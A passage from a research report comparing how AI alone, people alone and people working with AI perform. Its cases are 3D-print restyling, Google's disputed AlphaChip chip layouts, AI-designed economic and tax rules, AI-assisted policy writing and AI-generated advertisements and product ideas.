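Whether such interventions are worth the effort depends partly on how good the AI's designs are before anyone reviews them. Generative AI can restyle a 3D model of a household object, for example by giving a plain wall hook a new shape and texture, but the changes can thin the parts that carry the load. Manufactur3D's *Generative AI Personalises 3D Printed Objects while preserving strength* (2026) reports that only 26% of objects from conventional AI restyling were structurally viable.

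*MechStyle* (2025) presents a system that adds a mechanical simulation to the restyling. A user uploads a model or picks a preset object and describes the style they want, according to MIT's *Generative AI tool helps 3D print personal items that sustain daily use*. While the AI alters the shape, the simulation estimates the stresses in it, and the system uses these estimates to limit further changes that would weaken the object. Manufactur3D reports that this raised structural viability to as much as 100%.

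Simulating an AI-generated design change takes far longer than making it. According to slides from MIT CSAIL (2025), where the system originated, the AI took an average of 2.67 seconds to make a change, and a simulation took an average of 4.61 minutes. At that rate, 200 changes would take about nine minutes to make and 15.4 hours to simulate one by one. The researchers therefore looked for ways to simulate only at selected points without letting weak designs through. Managers face the same problem when people can't review every design, except that the scarce resource here is computer time.

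These figures compare an AI without a strength check to an AI with one. No people restyled objects by hand or reviewed the AI's objects, so we can't tell how many of the weak 74% a person would have caught. The comparison does show that "the AI alone" can refer to very different systems. A reviewer who adds a lot to an AI without a strength check might add little to an AI with one, though she could still notice that a restyled hook no longer fits over the door.

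### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

In chip design, people disagree about whether an AI working alone beats human engineers at all. Engineers have to decide where to place a chip's large components, called macros, such as blocks of memory. A good layout keeps the wires short, avoids congestion and lets signals arrive on time. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, Google researchers reported that an AI could produce a layout in under six hours. They had trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error against a score. The Register (2023) quotes their claim that its layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". Google later named the method AlphaChip.

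That claim is hard to judge without knowing how good the human layouts were. An Inquirer article, *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design*, described the human in the comparison as unspecified. The chips were also Google's own, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test on the same designs.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, tried the method on public designs instead. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), which they have revised since its first version, compares it with a human layout, a commercial tool and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about keeping ones that make things worse. These are the results for one version of a processor called Ariane, where the timing shortfall adds up how late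 signals arrive:

| Layout | Wire length compared with the human layout | Timing shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Human | — | 47 ns |
| Google's method, three variants | 1% shorter to 7% longer | 52 to 119 ns |
| Simulated annealing | 15% shorter | 117 ns |
| Commercial tool | 13% shorter | 197 ns |

On this design, Google's method didn't beat the human layout on timing, and its wires were about the same length or slightly longer. The annealing and commercial layouts had the shortest wires but did worse than the human layout on timing, so the ranking depends on whether timing or wire length matters more. On another processor, BlackParrot, the commercial tool's wires were 30% shorter than those in the best layout from Google's method. On Ariane, Google's method took 36 to 39 hours with eight graphics processors and hundreds of ordinary processors, while the commercial tool took about three minutes.

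Markov (2023), a chip-design specialist who has worked at Google and at the design-software company Synopsys, also attacked the paper, arguing that it relied on favourable measures and comparisons. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) defended their work in *That Chip Has Sailed* and said that the San Diego group's tests had skipped pre-training, in which the AI practises on other chips before starting a new one. They compared this to testing AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, without ever letting it see a game of Go.

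This was a serious objection to the original tests, because a method that learns from experience should be tested with that experience. The San Diego group later added pre-training and more computing power, and still didn't find that Google's method consistently beat the established ones. But the group couldn't reproduce Google's training exactly, because the practice chips Google used aren't public.

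The dispute isn't fully settled. In a 2023 note attached to the paper, *Nature* told readers that its performance claims were in question. It removed the note in 2024 and published an addendum with more detail about the method. The Association for Computing Machinery has since attached an expression of concern to a later version of Markov's critique while it investigates the article's content and disclosures. Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, asked Google for benchmark results and didn't get them. It quotes Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, who said that nobody could call the claims wrong but that Google could have published evidence from public benchmarks.

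Google's strongest remaining argument is that companies use the method. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* says the method has produced layouts for Google's AI chips and Axion processors, and that the chip company MediaTek has extended it for its own work. This shows that the layouts are good enough to contribute to working chips, but not that they are better than what engineers would have made with a commercial tool.

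It also does not show what the AI achieves alone. According to *A2Perf* (2025), which describes a set of tests for AI agents, chip designers use the AI to generate an initial layout and then refine it by hand. The quality of the finished chips may therefore come from the AI, the engineers' changes or both. The public debate has been about how the AI compares with people and with other software, and has not covered how the AI's first layout compares with the one the engineers approved.

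Other researchers have moved away from using AI to place every macro on an empty chip. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (2024) criticises that approach for long training times and unreliable results, and instead trains an AI to adjust an existing layout, which is usually the engineer's job. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) tries to learn what makes a layout good from experts' layouts, because quality depends on many factors besides wire length, including power delivery and electrical behaviour. If engineers know about factors that the score omits, their changes could improve a layout even when the AI's version scores better.

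A company could find out by keeping three versions of some of its layouts, one made by engineers without the AI, one made by the AI alone, and one made by the AI and refined by engineers. It would then run all three through the same wiring and timing software. This would be expensive, because engineers would have to redo work they had already finished another way. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes limiting the cost by repeating only a sample of tasks with the human alone or the AI alone, and taking more measurements for whichever comparison is harder to settle. In the paper's test on medical data, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone but didn't beat the AI alone.

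## How do AI-made public policies fare when people judge and edit them?

In small economic games where people can try several sets of rules, they often vote for an AI's rules over rules that people designed. There is much less evidence on whether people improve the policies an AI writes. In a small Polish study, a proposal that a person and several AI tools produced together averaged 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the better of two AI-written proposals and 2.7 for a human-written one. These studies measured votes, ratings and hours of work, and none followed a policy after a government adopted it.

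### A rule trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained an AI to design a redistribution rule for a four-player game. In each round, one player receives 10 coins and the other three receive between 2 and 10 each, depending on the version of the game. Each player decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and the rule divides it among the players.

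The researchers tested the AI's rule against three standard ones. Suppose the richer player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while each poorer player has 2 coins and contributes both. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, and the standard rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian (equal shares) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian (in proportion to coins contributed) | 8.0 | 3.2 |
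| Liberal egalitarian (in proportion to the share of her coins that each player contributed) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. With equal shares, a player who contributes a coin gets only 0.4 of a coin back, so she does best by contributing nothing and taking her share of what the others put in. Contributions fell over the ten rounds. The libertarian rule removes this incentive but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards poorer players who give generously, but the richer player in the example gets back only half of what she put in. In the experiment, richer players contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer.

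To train the AI, the researchers first collected about 4,000 records of people playing the game and taught neural networks to imitate them. They needed these virtual players because training the AI on live games would have cost too much and taken too long. The virtual players also voted. The chance that one of them preferred rule A to rule B was

1 / (1 + e^(−1.4d))

where d is how much more A had paid her over the whole game, measured in multiples of the coins she received each round. If A had paid her one extra round's worth of coins, she would vote for it about 80% of the time.

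Reinforcement learning then adjusted the AI's rule to win as many simulated votes as possible against a rival rule. Next, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again for money. The researchers used the new data to improve the virtual players and repeated the process.

The rule that came out of this resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. It won most of the votes against every rival:

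| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% of 776 |
| Libertarian | 60.8% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% of 1,744 |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested virtual players | 57.2% of 736 |
| Human referees | 62.4% of 244 |

The liberal egalitarian rule was the hardest for the AI's rule to beat. When the poorer players had only 2 coins each, the AI's rule got 47.4% of the votes and the liberal egalitarian rule got the rest, which is statistically a tie.

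The referees were 61 people who had played the game before. They practised for about an hour on virtual players, trying to win votes as the AI had, and earned £2 for each vote they won. They were less responsive than the AI to what players contributed, and in particular gave too little to poorer players who had put in most of what they had. Unlike the AI's rule, the referees could also take earlier rounds into account when they divided the fund.

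The referees had an hour's practice, much less than the AI had, though Koster and colleagues point out that people bring a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair sharing. The experiment compared referees working without AI to the AI's unedited rule. The referees never got to adjust that rule, so the experiment can't show whether a combination would have done better than either alone.

### What the vote measured

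The votes are good evidence of players' preferences within the game, because players had played under both rules and their choice affected their pay. Each rule's share of the votes determined the odds that the bonus rounds would use it, so no player could gain by voting against their real preference.

A rule trained on votes could favor the majority at the minority's expense. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majority rule carries this risk in general, but in their game, exploiting the richer player didn't work. The AI trained on self-interested virtual players paid out mainly to the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone and gave even the poorer players reason to dislike the result. The richer player's protection depended on being able to withhold coins, so a minority with nothing to withhold, such as people too ill to work, wouldn't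 have it.

The players also didn't know whether a person or an AI had set the rule, and they learned how it worked by playing, not by reading a description. Voters judging a real proposal would usually know who had written it and would have to imagine its effects. Unlike taxpayers, the players couldn't hide their coins, move to another group or lobby for an exemption. The researchers say their results don't support "AI government", and that elected representatives should remain responsible for carrying out policy.

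*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews later work on AI-designed rules, including a version of the voting method that starts from a random rule and needs no human-designed rivals. People still play the game and vote on the rules. After about seven rounds of voting and retraining, this version produced a rule that was more popular than strong rules designed by people.

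### When researchers simplified the AI's rule

People did add something as designers in a follow-up experiment, described in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024). Four players draw on a shared pool, and whatever they give back grows by 40%. If they keep too much, the pool runs out. This time the researchers trained the AI to maximise the total amount players took home, not their votes.

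In the first test, 160 groups of four people each played up to 40 rounds. The AI allocated the money in 40 groups, and one of three formulas written by the researchers allocated it in each of the others. The AI's groups took home about 150% more than groups under the most productive formula, which allocated money in proportion to past contributions. They were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. The AI had learned to adjust its generosity to how full the pool was, and to reduce payments temporarily to players who kept too much instead of shutting them out for good.

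The researchers studied this behaviour and wrote a simpler version of the AI's rule that people could understand. It performed about as well as the original, and players liked it more.

Whether this counts as synergy depends on the human-alone baseline. The three formulas were points on a scale from equal to proportional sharing, chosen to show why the problem is hard, and a team of economists could have devised better ones. Still, the researchers had the clear job of making the rule explainable, which the AI hadn't been trained to do, and doing so reduced earnings little, if at all.

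### Tax rates in simulation and with people

The AI Economist, a system developed at the software company Salesforce, designs income taxes (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022). It uses a simulated economy in which AI workers collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. Some workers earn more per house than others. An AI planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to everyone in equal shares. The workers and the planner are trained at the same time through reinforcement learning. The workers learn to earn as much as they can for their effort, and the planner learns which rates produce the best results given how workers respond.

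The planner's main target was productivity (total income) multiplied by equality (one minus the Gini coefficient). In one four-worker economy, it scored 12% higher on this measure than rates from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets taxes based on the distribution of incomes and how strongly people respond to tax. The planner did better than the formula even though the workers learned to lower their tax bills by alternating between high and low incomes. In a simpler economy where the formula is known to be optimal, the planner arrived at the same answer.

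Those results all come from simulated workers. An earlier version of the work, also called *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), tested tax systems on people. Groups of four American crowdworkers played a five-minute version of the game for money, once under each of four tax systems. On equality times productivity, the AI's rates had beaten the Saez formula by 16% in simulation, but with people they only did about as well. They clearly beat having no taxes. According to the paper's text, they also beat US federal rates, but according to a caption they only rival them. On another measure, which gives more weight to people who end up with less money, the AI's rates significantly beat all three alternatives.

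The human test differed from the simulation in several ways. The researchers removed trading because they couldn't make it easy enough to use. They also used a fixed set of rates, whereas the simulated planner could change its rates every tax period. People also walled off resources and trapped one another in corners, which the AI workers hadn't done.

The researchers had also, in a sense, reviewed the rates before people played under them. They picked the rates from several sets the AI had produced, after finding that some kinds didn't carry over well to new settings, and cut the income thresholds to a third because people earned less than the AI workers. Nobody tested the AI's rates without these changes, so we don't know how much the researchers' choices helped.

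Tacchetti and colleagues, who include people from both research groups, doubt that voters would accept the AI's tax rates. In the original study, rates exceeded 50% at every income level and reached 80% for people on lower incomes. Low earners still came out ahead because the revenue was returned in equal shares. But few governments would propose taking 80% of each additional dollar a poor person earns. Zheng and colleagues say their conclusions are not meant for the real world. A later study used the AI Economist to balance deaths and unemployment during the Covid-19 pandemic, but its predicted benefits also came from a simulation.

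### Group statements that people criticise

Most policies are texts, which people can criticise. Tessler and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, an AI that helps groups write a shared statement on a contested question. Participants give their opinions, the AI drafts statements for the group, participants criticise them, and the AI redrafts. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often prefer the AI's statements to ones by human mediators.

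That comparison tests whether an AI can replace the mediator, but not whether the criticism improved the AI's draft, because participants had a say under both kinds of mediator. Measuring the effect of the criticism would require comparing the AI's first draft with its revised one.

A group's approval of a statement may also mean little if the statement avoids hard choices. Anthis and colleagues saw this problem when they had AI agents, each speaking for a simulated person, write policies on AI safety. The simulated people were so easily satisfied by written statements that every discussion ended as early as it could. The researchers then switched the task to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for the others, and real disagreements appeared.

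They then had 746 real people try three ways of setting such a budget. In the first, the person joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed the person and then took part on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone. Most people preferred to take part themselves. They rated being represented by an agent lower, but above leaving the budget to a single AI. Representation by an agent closed about 70% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part in person.

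These ratings measure whether people found the process satisfying and fair. They don't show that any budget was better than another. In the simulations, agents gained influence when people told them to write longer messages or cooperate less, so someone who knows how to instruct an agent could have more say than her neighbours.

### Policy notes from people, AI and both

The most direct test of human review is to compare the same kind of policy text written by people, by AI, and by AI with human editing. Safaei and Longo (2024) did this with government briefing notes in *The End of the Policy Analyst?*. Two panels of retired senior public servants judged the notes against a set of criteria. Only one panel knew that AI was involved, so comparing the panels can show whether knowing this affected their judgements.

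Safaei and Longo found that the AI couldn't write useful briefings on its own, though its notes might supplement an analyst's work. Their finding doesn't show whether editing made the AI's notes as good as the human ones or better, and the AI is several generations old. In another early test, *ChatGPT in public policy teaching* (Casey, 2024), students at one Australian university used ChatGPT to brief a government minister. ANU's *AI has policymaking potential, but it can’t brief a minister* reports that the briefs contained factual errors and misrepresented data. They also didn't respond to the political circumstances.

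The Polish study used newer systems and got a more favourable result. For *Projektowanie behawioralne polityk publicznych* ("Behavioural Design of Public Policies"), Olejniczak and Wojtowicz produced four short proposals for reducing food waste in Warsaw. In spring 2025, 15 people with long experience of Polish public administration rated how convincing each proposal was from 1 to 5 and chose one to recommend to the city. They didn't know how the researchers had made the proposals.

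| Who wrote it | Proposal | Promised cut in waste | Average rating | Recommended by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, from a real city project | Legal guidance for small restaurants | None stated | 2.7 | 3 |
| AI, using the web | App, shared fridges and cookery classes for households | 25% | 3.9 | 3 |
| AI, using the web and ten chosen sources | Information campaign and food sharing for all residents | 20% | 3.5 | 3 |
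| A person working with several AI tools | Longer lunch breaks and smaller portions in schools | 30–40% | 4.1 | 6 |

In this report's terms, the combination shows augmentation of 1.4 points, which is fairly large, and synergy of 0.2, which is tiny. With 15 raters, that synergy amounts to three rating points out of a possible 75. The recommendations are also weak evidence, because the combined proposal would have had about a 15% chance of getting six or more votes if everyone had picked at random.

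A larger problem is that every proposal contained a different policy. Some experts doubted that fear of the law stopped restaurants from giving food away, which is an objection to the policy regardless of who wrote it. The order of the ratings also matches the order of the promised cuts in waste, though nobody knows which plan would have saved the most food. Four proposals can't show that the promises caused the ratings, but an official may well find the promise of a 40% cut more convincing than the promise of better-informed restaurant owners.

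The person did much more than edit the combined proposal. Two AI tools suggested target groups, and she chose school and nursery canteens, leaving out the city's other canteens. Another tool diagnosed why canteens waste food. She then gave two tools 41 sources, compared their solutions, chose one and put the final text together. Those sources came from two literature reviews that had each taken months. The AI-only proposals had ten chosen sources or none, so some of the combined proposal's small advantage may be due to better material rather than her judgement.

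Olejniczak and Wojtowicz suggest they got better results than Safaei and Longo because AI had improved and because they gave it detailed instructions. Either could be true. Some of their experts also suspected that an AI had written the human proposal, so even experienced officials may not be able to recognise AI writing reliably.

### Drafting faster and revising longer

In 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that began inside the British government, produced two reviews for two government departments of the research on how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity. Researchers wrote one without AI and the other with tools including Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4. The trial, reported by PublicTechnology, a news site that covers the UK public sector, measured how the researchers spent their time.

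| Stage | People only | People with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and synthesis | 55.5 hours | 34.5 hours |
| Choosing studies | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| Analysis | 34 hours | 15 hours |
| Revision | 18.25 hours | 27.5 hours |
| Reported total | 117.75 hours | 90.5 hours |

(The AI-assisted stages add up to 91 hours, not 90.5, presumably because of rounding.)

AI saved about 36 hours before the revision stage, but its draft then took about 50% longer to revise than the human draft. The departments had judged the human draft to be stronger, so it needed less work. The extra revision took about nine hours, a quarter of the time saved, and is easy to overlook because the AI draft arrived sooner.

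The two reviews shared only four references. The human review had 16 others, and the AI-assisted one had 18. Two of their three conclusions were similar. The low overlap could mean that AI finds relevant studies that people don't, or that both searches were rather arbitrary. There was only one review of each kind, on one topic, so some of the difference in hours could be due to differences between the researchers. Nobody had an AI write a review alone, so the trial can't show whether the human work improved on what AI would have produced.

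### What policymakers say they prefer

Officials seem to want human review even where its benefits are unproven. Burlacu, in *GenAI: Substitute or Complement in Evidence Synthesis*, asked 813 Italian policymakers to choose between research summaries that differed in cost, delivery time and whether experts wrote them, an AI wrote them, or an AI wrote them and an expert reviewed them. At a given cost and delivery time, policymakers preferred the AI summary with expert review to both alternatives. They strongly disliked having an AI work alone, even when that was cheaper and faster. They were more willing to accept the AI when told it had been validated for this kind of work.

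The policymakers were choosing between descriptions, so their answers show what they trust, not which summaries were most accurate. They may have assumed that an expert's review would be thorough, but the description would also fit an expert who had only an hour to check a summary of 50 papers.

Australian officials hold similar views. *The future of generative AI in policy work* (2025), by UNSW's Public Service Research Group, drew on the views of 37 senior public servants from 22 agencies. They disagreed about how useful AI would be but widely agreed that policy work with AI needs adequate human oversight. Their caution came partly from the Robodebt scheme, in which the Australian government used an automated system to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom didn't owe it.

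### What human judgement can add

People could contribute local knowledge. An AI may propose a sensible programme without knowing that the city tried it last year or that the school kitchens have no room for extra bins. *What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies that language models and local experts recommended for homelessness in decision scenarios from four cities. The models' recommendations varied in how they compared with the experts'. The researchers also ran recommendations from both through a simulation of one city, and concluded that models could offer useful ideas if people with local expertise were involved. But a model that disagrees with a local expert isn't necessarily wrong, and the study didn't test models and experts working together.

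People have a different role when a policy's goals are contested. Someone has to choose the measure of welfare before the AI starts, because data can't settle how much equality is worth. Suppose one tax plan produces a total income of 100 with equality of 0.6, and another produces 80 with equality of 0.8. The AI Economist multiplies the two numbers, which gives 60 and 64, so it would prefer the second plan. A government that cared more about income might square it before multiplying, which gives 6,000 and 5,120, and prefer the first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also notes that the ranking of the AI Economist's taxes depends on the measure of welfare, and on people not responding in ways the simulation leaves out. An editor who sees only the finished tax rates can't tell what a different measure would have produced.

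A policy may also need people's involvement to be legitimate, whether or not they improve it. Tacchetti and colleagues argue that policies gain legitimacy by being open and understandable, and that training an AI on votes leaves out the deliberation, institutions and representatives that democracy also needs. The preferences of the 746 people who tried three ways of setting a budget support this. A policy might fail just because people regard it as imposed by a machine, for example if they refuse to comply with it.

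People who doubt that editing helps can point to the human referees, who did worse than the AI, and to the Polish proposal, where a person put in far more effort for a gain of 0.2 rating points. Editors may also understand a policy less well if they didn't draft it, as reportedly happened with AI-written bills in Congress. In *How AI will reshape government analysis*, the Government Analysis Function, which represents analysts across the British civil service, lists "skill fade" from outsourcing too much thinking as a risk.

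There is little evidence that editing a finished text helps, but the case for involving people earlier is stronger. In the Polish study a person chose which problem to work on, and in the two DeepMind games the AI learned from people's behaviour. The simplified sharing rule is the best example of a useful change made afterwards, but the researchers who simplified it had built the game and studied how the AI's rule worked, which an official given a finished draft and a deadline has not done.

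Even enthusiasts for AI drafting tend to see the text as a starting point. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small project in which an AI wrote a plan for reducing violent crime, had simulated stakeholders criticise it, and revised it over several rounds. The plan became more detailed and better matched to the evidence than one from a single request, but RAND still considered it suitable only for opening a discussion led by people. The simulated stakeholders were prompts to the same kind of AI that wrote the draft, so they could easily miss the same problems, and a police chief or local shopkeeper could raise objections that the simulation had missed.

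## Do people improve AI-made products and advertisements?

People who make advertisements or product ideas with AI mostly do at least as well as people who work without it, but few experiments have compared their work with what the AI makes alone. In one that did, ads that mixed human and AI work got fewer clicks than ads the AI made from scratch. Unlike most policies, advertisements are easy to test in use, because an advertiser can run two versions and count the clicks.

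### When AI edits a human advertisement

*The Impact of Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (Lee, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) compared ads by human experts, human ads that an image generator had altered, and ads that the generator made from scratch. The ads made from scratch beat the experts' ads, but the altered ones didn't. Lee, Todri, Adamopoulos and Ghose then added a field test. Compass Lexecon, a consultancy that Ghose advises, summarises it in *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025).

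The generator altered parts of the experts' pictures, such as backgrounds or faces, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. For the field test, the researchers bought space on Google's display network, which places banners on websites and in apps. The ads were for cosmetics and beauty brands and received 4,026 clicks from 105,999 showings, according to Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*. Dataïads sells AI-made ads, so it has an interest in the result.

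| Advertisement | Share of showings that led to a click |
|---|---|
| Made by a human expert | 3.73% |
| Made by a human expert, altered by AI | Not significantly better than the expert's |
| Made by AI | 4.44% |
| AI involved, and labelled as such | 2.56% |

The test had ten versions of the ads. If each was shown equally often, a gap as large as the one between 3.73% and 4.44% would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

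This study has all the baselines, and the combination shows neither augmentation nor synergy. But the AI edited people's work, and nobody corrected the AI's ads, so the study can't show whether human review would have made those ads better or worse.

The researchers attribute the poor results of editing to the constraints it puts on the generator. A generator that replaces a background has to keep the expert's layout and the size of the product, and the new background has to fit the rest of the image. People in the laboratory experiment found the altered ads novel but less realistic, and the less realistic an ad looked, the less they wanted to buy the product. When the generator made the whole picture, it could set the composition, colours and perspective together, and people found these ads easier to take in and more emotionally engaging.

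Letting the AI redesign the product's packaging as well added about 15% more clicks, according to Dataïads. That fits the explanation about constraints. The result is less useful to a seller, because the ad shows a bottle that nobody can buy, and clicks on it don't measure sales of the real one.

With text, having AI edit human writing has worked better than having it write from scratch, at least with older AI. *Algorithmic Copywriting* (2019, later updated) describes 20 health advertisements that ran on Microsoft's advertising platform in spring 2020. Human-written ads got 32% more clicks after an AI rephrased them, while ads that an AI wrote from scratch got 28% fewer clicks than the human ones. The sample is small and the AI predates modern chatbots, but the result suggests that the harm from editing in the newer study may be specific to pictures, where a mismatched background is easy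 to see.

### Do AI ads beat human ones?

Studies conflict on whether AI ads are better than human ones. If they clearly were, people would have less to add. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people preferred AI-written ads based on principles of persuasion 59.1% of the time, but showed no clear preference when the ads targeted their personality. In *The Impact of Collaboration with AI Technology on Human Performance* (Cao, 2025), an experiment with 100 human writers, raters found human-written Twitter ads more appealing and relevant than AI-generated ones.

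Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) describes a test of 20 ads for 10 brands on 3,000 Americans. The research firm Ipsos and two of the university's faculty members paired human ads from before 2021 with AI ads made from the same briefs. The human ads did slightly better. An agency and a client had presumably already approved them, so the test may have compared reviewed human ads with unreviewed AI ones.

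*AI in Disguise*, a conference presentation by Netzer (2026), uses a much larger dataset of more than 16 billion showings and 116 million clicks. It compares 4,633 "sibling ads", AI-generated and human-made pictures that the same advertisers ran under identical campaign conditions. The AI pictures got more clicks than the human-made ones, but only if they didn't look AI-generated. This fits the drop in clicks that Lee and colleagues saw when they labelled AI ads.

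It also suggests that a reviewer could help by rejecting pictures that look artificial. Advertisers may already have done some of this, since they presumably launched the AI pictures they liked and dropped others. If so, the good results are partly due to their choices. To measure how much their choices helped, someone would have to run ads with a random sample of the pictures they rejected.

In a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company, marketers used AI to generate backgrounds, and the designs had to meet the brand's standards before the test. Daviet and Nishimura, who ran the study, also used a learning system to search for pictures likely to do well. According to INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign*, the resulting ads beat both human designs and pictures from an AI tuned only for looks. These comparisons don't separate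 the effects of the generator, the search and the brand check.

### Ads made by a person and an AI agent

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied people and AI making ads together from the start. They recruited 2,234 Americans online and assigned each to work with another person or with an AI agent, without saying which. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many good ads as it could for a think tank's annual report. Partners could chat, edit the text, choose stock photographs and generate images on a shared screen. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could do everything except submit an ad, so a person approved every one.

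People working with the agent produced 50% more ads per worker than people in human pairs. Given the total of 11,024 ads, that is about 5.8 ads for a person with the agent and 3.9 for each member of a human pair. A human pair made nearly eight ads, so replacing one member with the agent would reduce output by about a quarter. Human pairs also had to agree before submitting, which probably slowed them down.

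A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads from 1 to 7. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of them on the social network X, where the ads were shown 4.9 million times and clicked 7,546 times.

| Measure | Person with AI, compared with human pair |
|---|---|
| Rating of the text | 0.32 points higher |
| Rating of the image | 0.14 points lower |
| Raters' likelihood of clicking | No significant difference |
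| Clicks on X | No significant difference |
| Cost per click on X | No significant difference |
| Time spent reading the report | No significant difference |

The confidence interval runs from about 6% fewer clicks for the person with AI to about 4% more, so a gain like the 19% that Lee and colleagues found is very unlikely here. Each extra point in the text's rating went with about 3.5% more clicks. An advantage of 0.32 points would therefore add about 1%, which is too small for this test to detect reliably.

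Platforms also choose who sees each ad, so two ads in the same test can reach different audiences. Ju and Aral therefore treat their results as the combined effect of the ads and X's targeting. The same problem could affect field tests on other platforms.

The experiment didn't test AI alone or one person working alone. It therefore can't show synergy, and it can't show augmentation in the usual sense because the human baseline had an extra person. It does suggest that an AI can partly replace a second person. However, the participants came from the general public, and professional designers might have chosen better images.

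People working with the agent made 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people in human pairs, and left more of the writing to their partner. Those who delegated more got better text, and those who mostly discussed the task made more and better ads than those who chatted socially with the agent. But people chose how they worked, so the more capable participants may have been more businesslike.

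### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble. There, 791 employees spent a day developing products to meet real needs of their business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Several independent evaluators judged each proposal, and the best proposals went to the units' leaders.

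One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. AI also made up for gaps in people's expertise. Without AI, researchers tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but both groups' proposals were more balanced with it. This is good evidence of augmentation because the participants were experienced and the problems were real. Four Procter & Gamble employees helped write the paper.

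The experiment had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the employees improved on what the AI would have proposed. The researchers instead looked separately at how people generated ideas and how they chose among them. The AI mainly made the ideas better and did little to improve the choice. The researchers conclude that human judgement still has value in selecting ideas. That is plausible, but an AI choosing by itself might have picked equally well or better.

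### More value, less novelty

*The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) compared ideas from people with ideas from people guiding an AI. The first set came from an open contest, in which 125 entrants proposed businesses that reuse materials or cut waste. The researchers produced the second set by prompting a language model. Each of 300 evaluators judged 13 of the 234 ideas.

The human ideas were more novel, both on average and among the most novel entries. The human-AI ideas scored higher on financial value, environmental value and overall quality. People contributed to the human-AI ideas mainly by writing prompts, so these ideas were close to being the work of AI alone. But the study had no AI-only group, so it can't show how much the prompting helped or whether further editing would have restored some novelty.

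Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled 28 studies of creative work, with 8,214 participants. They found almost no difference in creativity between AI alone and people alone (g = −0.05), but people with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.27). These figures don't establish that people and AI do better together than either does alone, because the two averages come from different sets of comparisons, which may involve different tasks.

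The largest effect was on variety. Ideas people produced with AI were much more alike than those produced without it (g = −0.86). Ju and Aral found the same for ads, whose wording was closer to the group's average when people worked with the agent. A person may not notice this loss, because each of her own ideas can be better than before, and the loss shows only when someone compares many people's work.

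### Why variety matters when only one design wins

A firm that collects twenty product ideas and develops one cares about the best idea, not the average. The best of twenty tends to be better if the ideas differ, because similar ideas tend to succeed or fail together. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the expected quality of the best one is

average + σ × √(1 − ρ) × m

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, ρ is the correlation in quality between any two ideas, and m depends on how many there are. For twenty ideas, m is about 1.87.

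Suppose people's own ideas average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and are unrelated to each other. Using AI raises the average by 0.27 standard deviations, to 52.7.

| Source of the twenty ideas | Average | Correlation | Expected best idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 0 | 68.7 |
| People with AI, equally varied | 52.7 | 0 | 71.4 |
| People with AI, more alike | 52.7 | 0.5 | 65.9 |

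In this hypothetical example, AI improves the average but makes the winner worse once the correlation, ρ, exceeds about 0.27. ρ can't be inferred from the pooled figure of −0.86, because that figure measures how similar the ideas are, and similarly worded ideas can differ in quality. At Procter & Gamble, AI raised the quality of ideas without reducing the variation in quality.

Variety is also worth more to a firm whose reviewers can recognise its best idea. If the idea they pick is on average only half as far above the rest as the best one, the correlation between the firm's ideas could rise to about 0.5 before AI did any harm.

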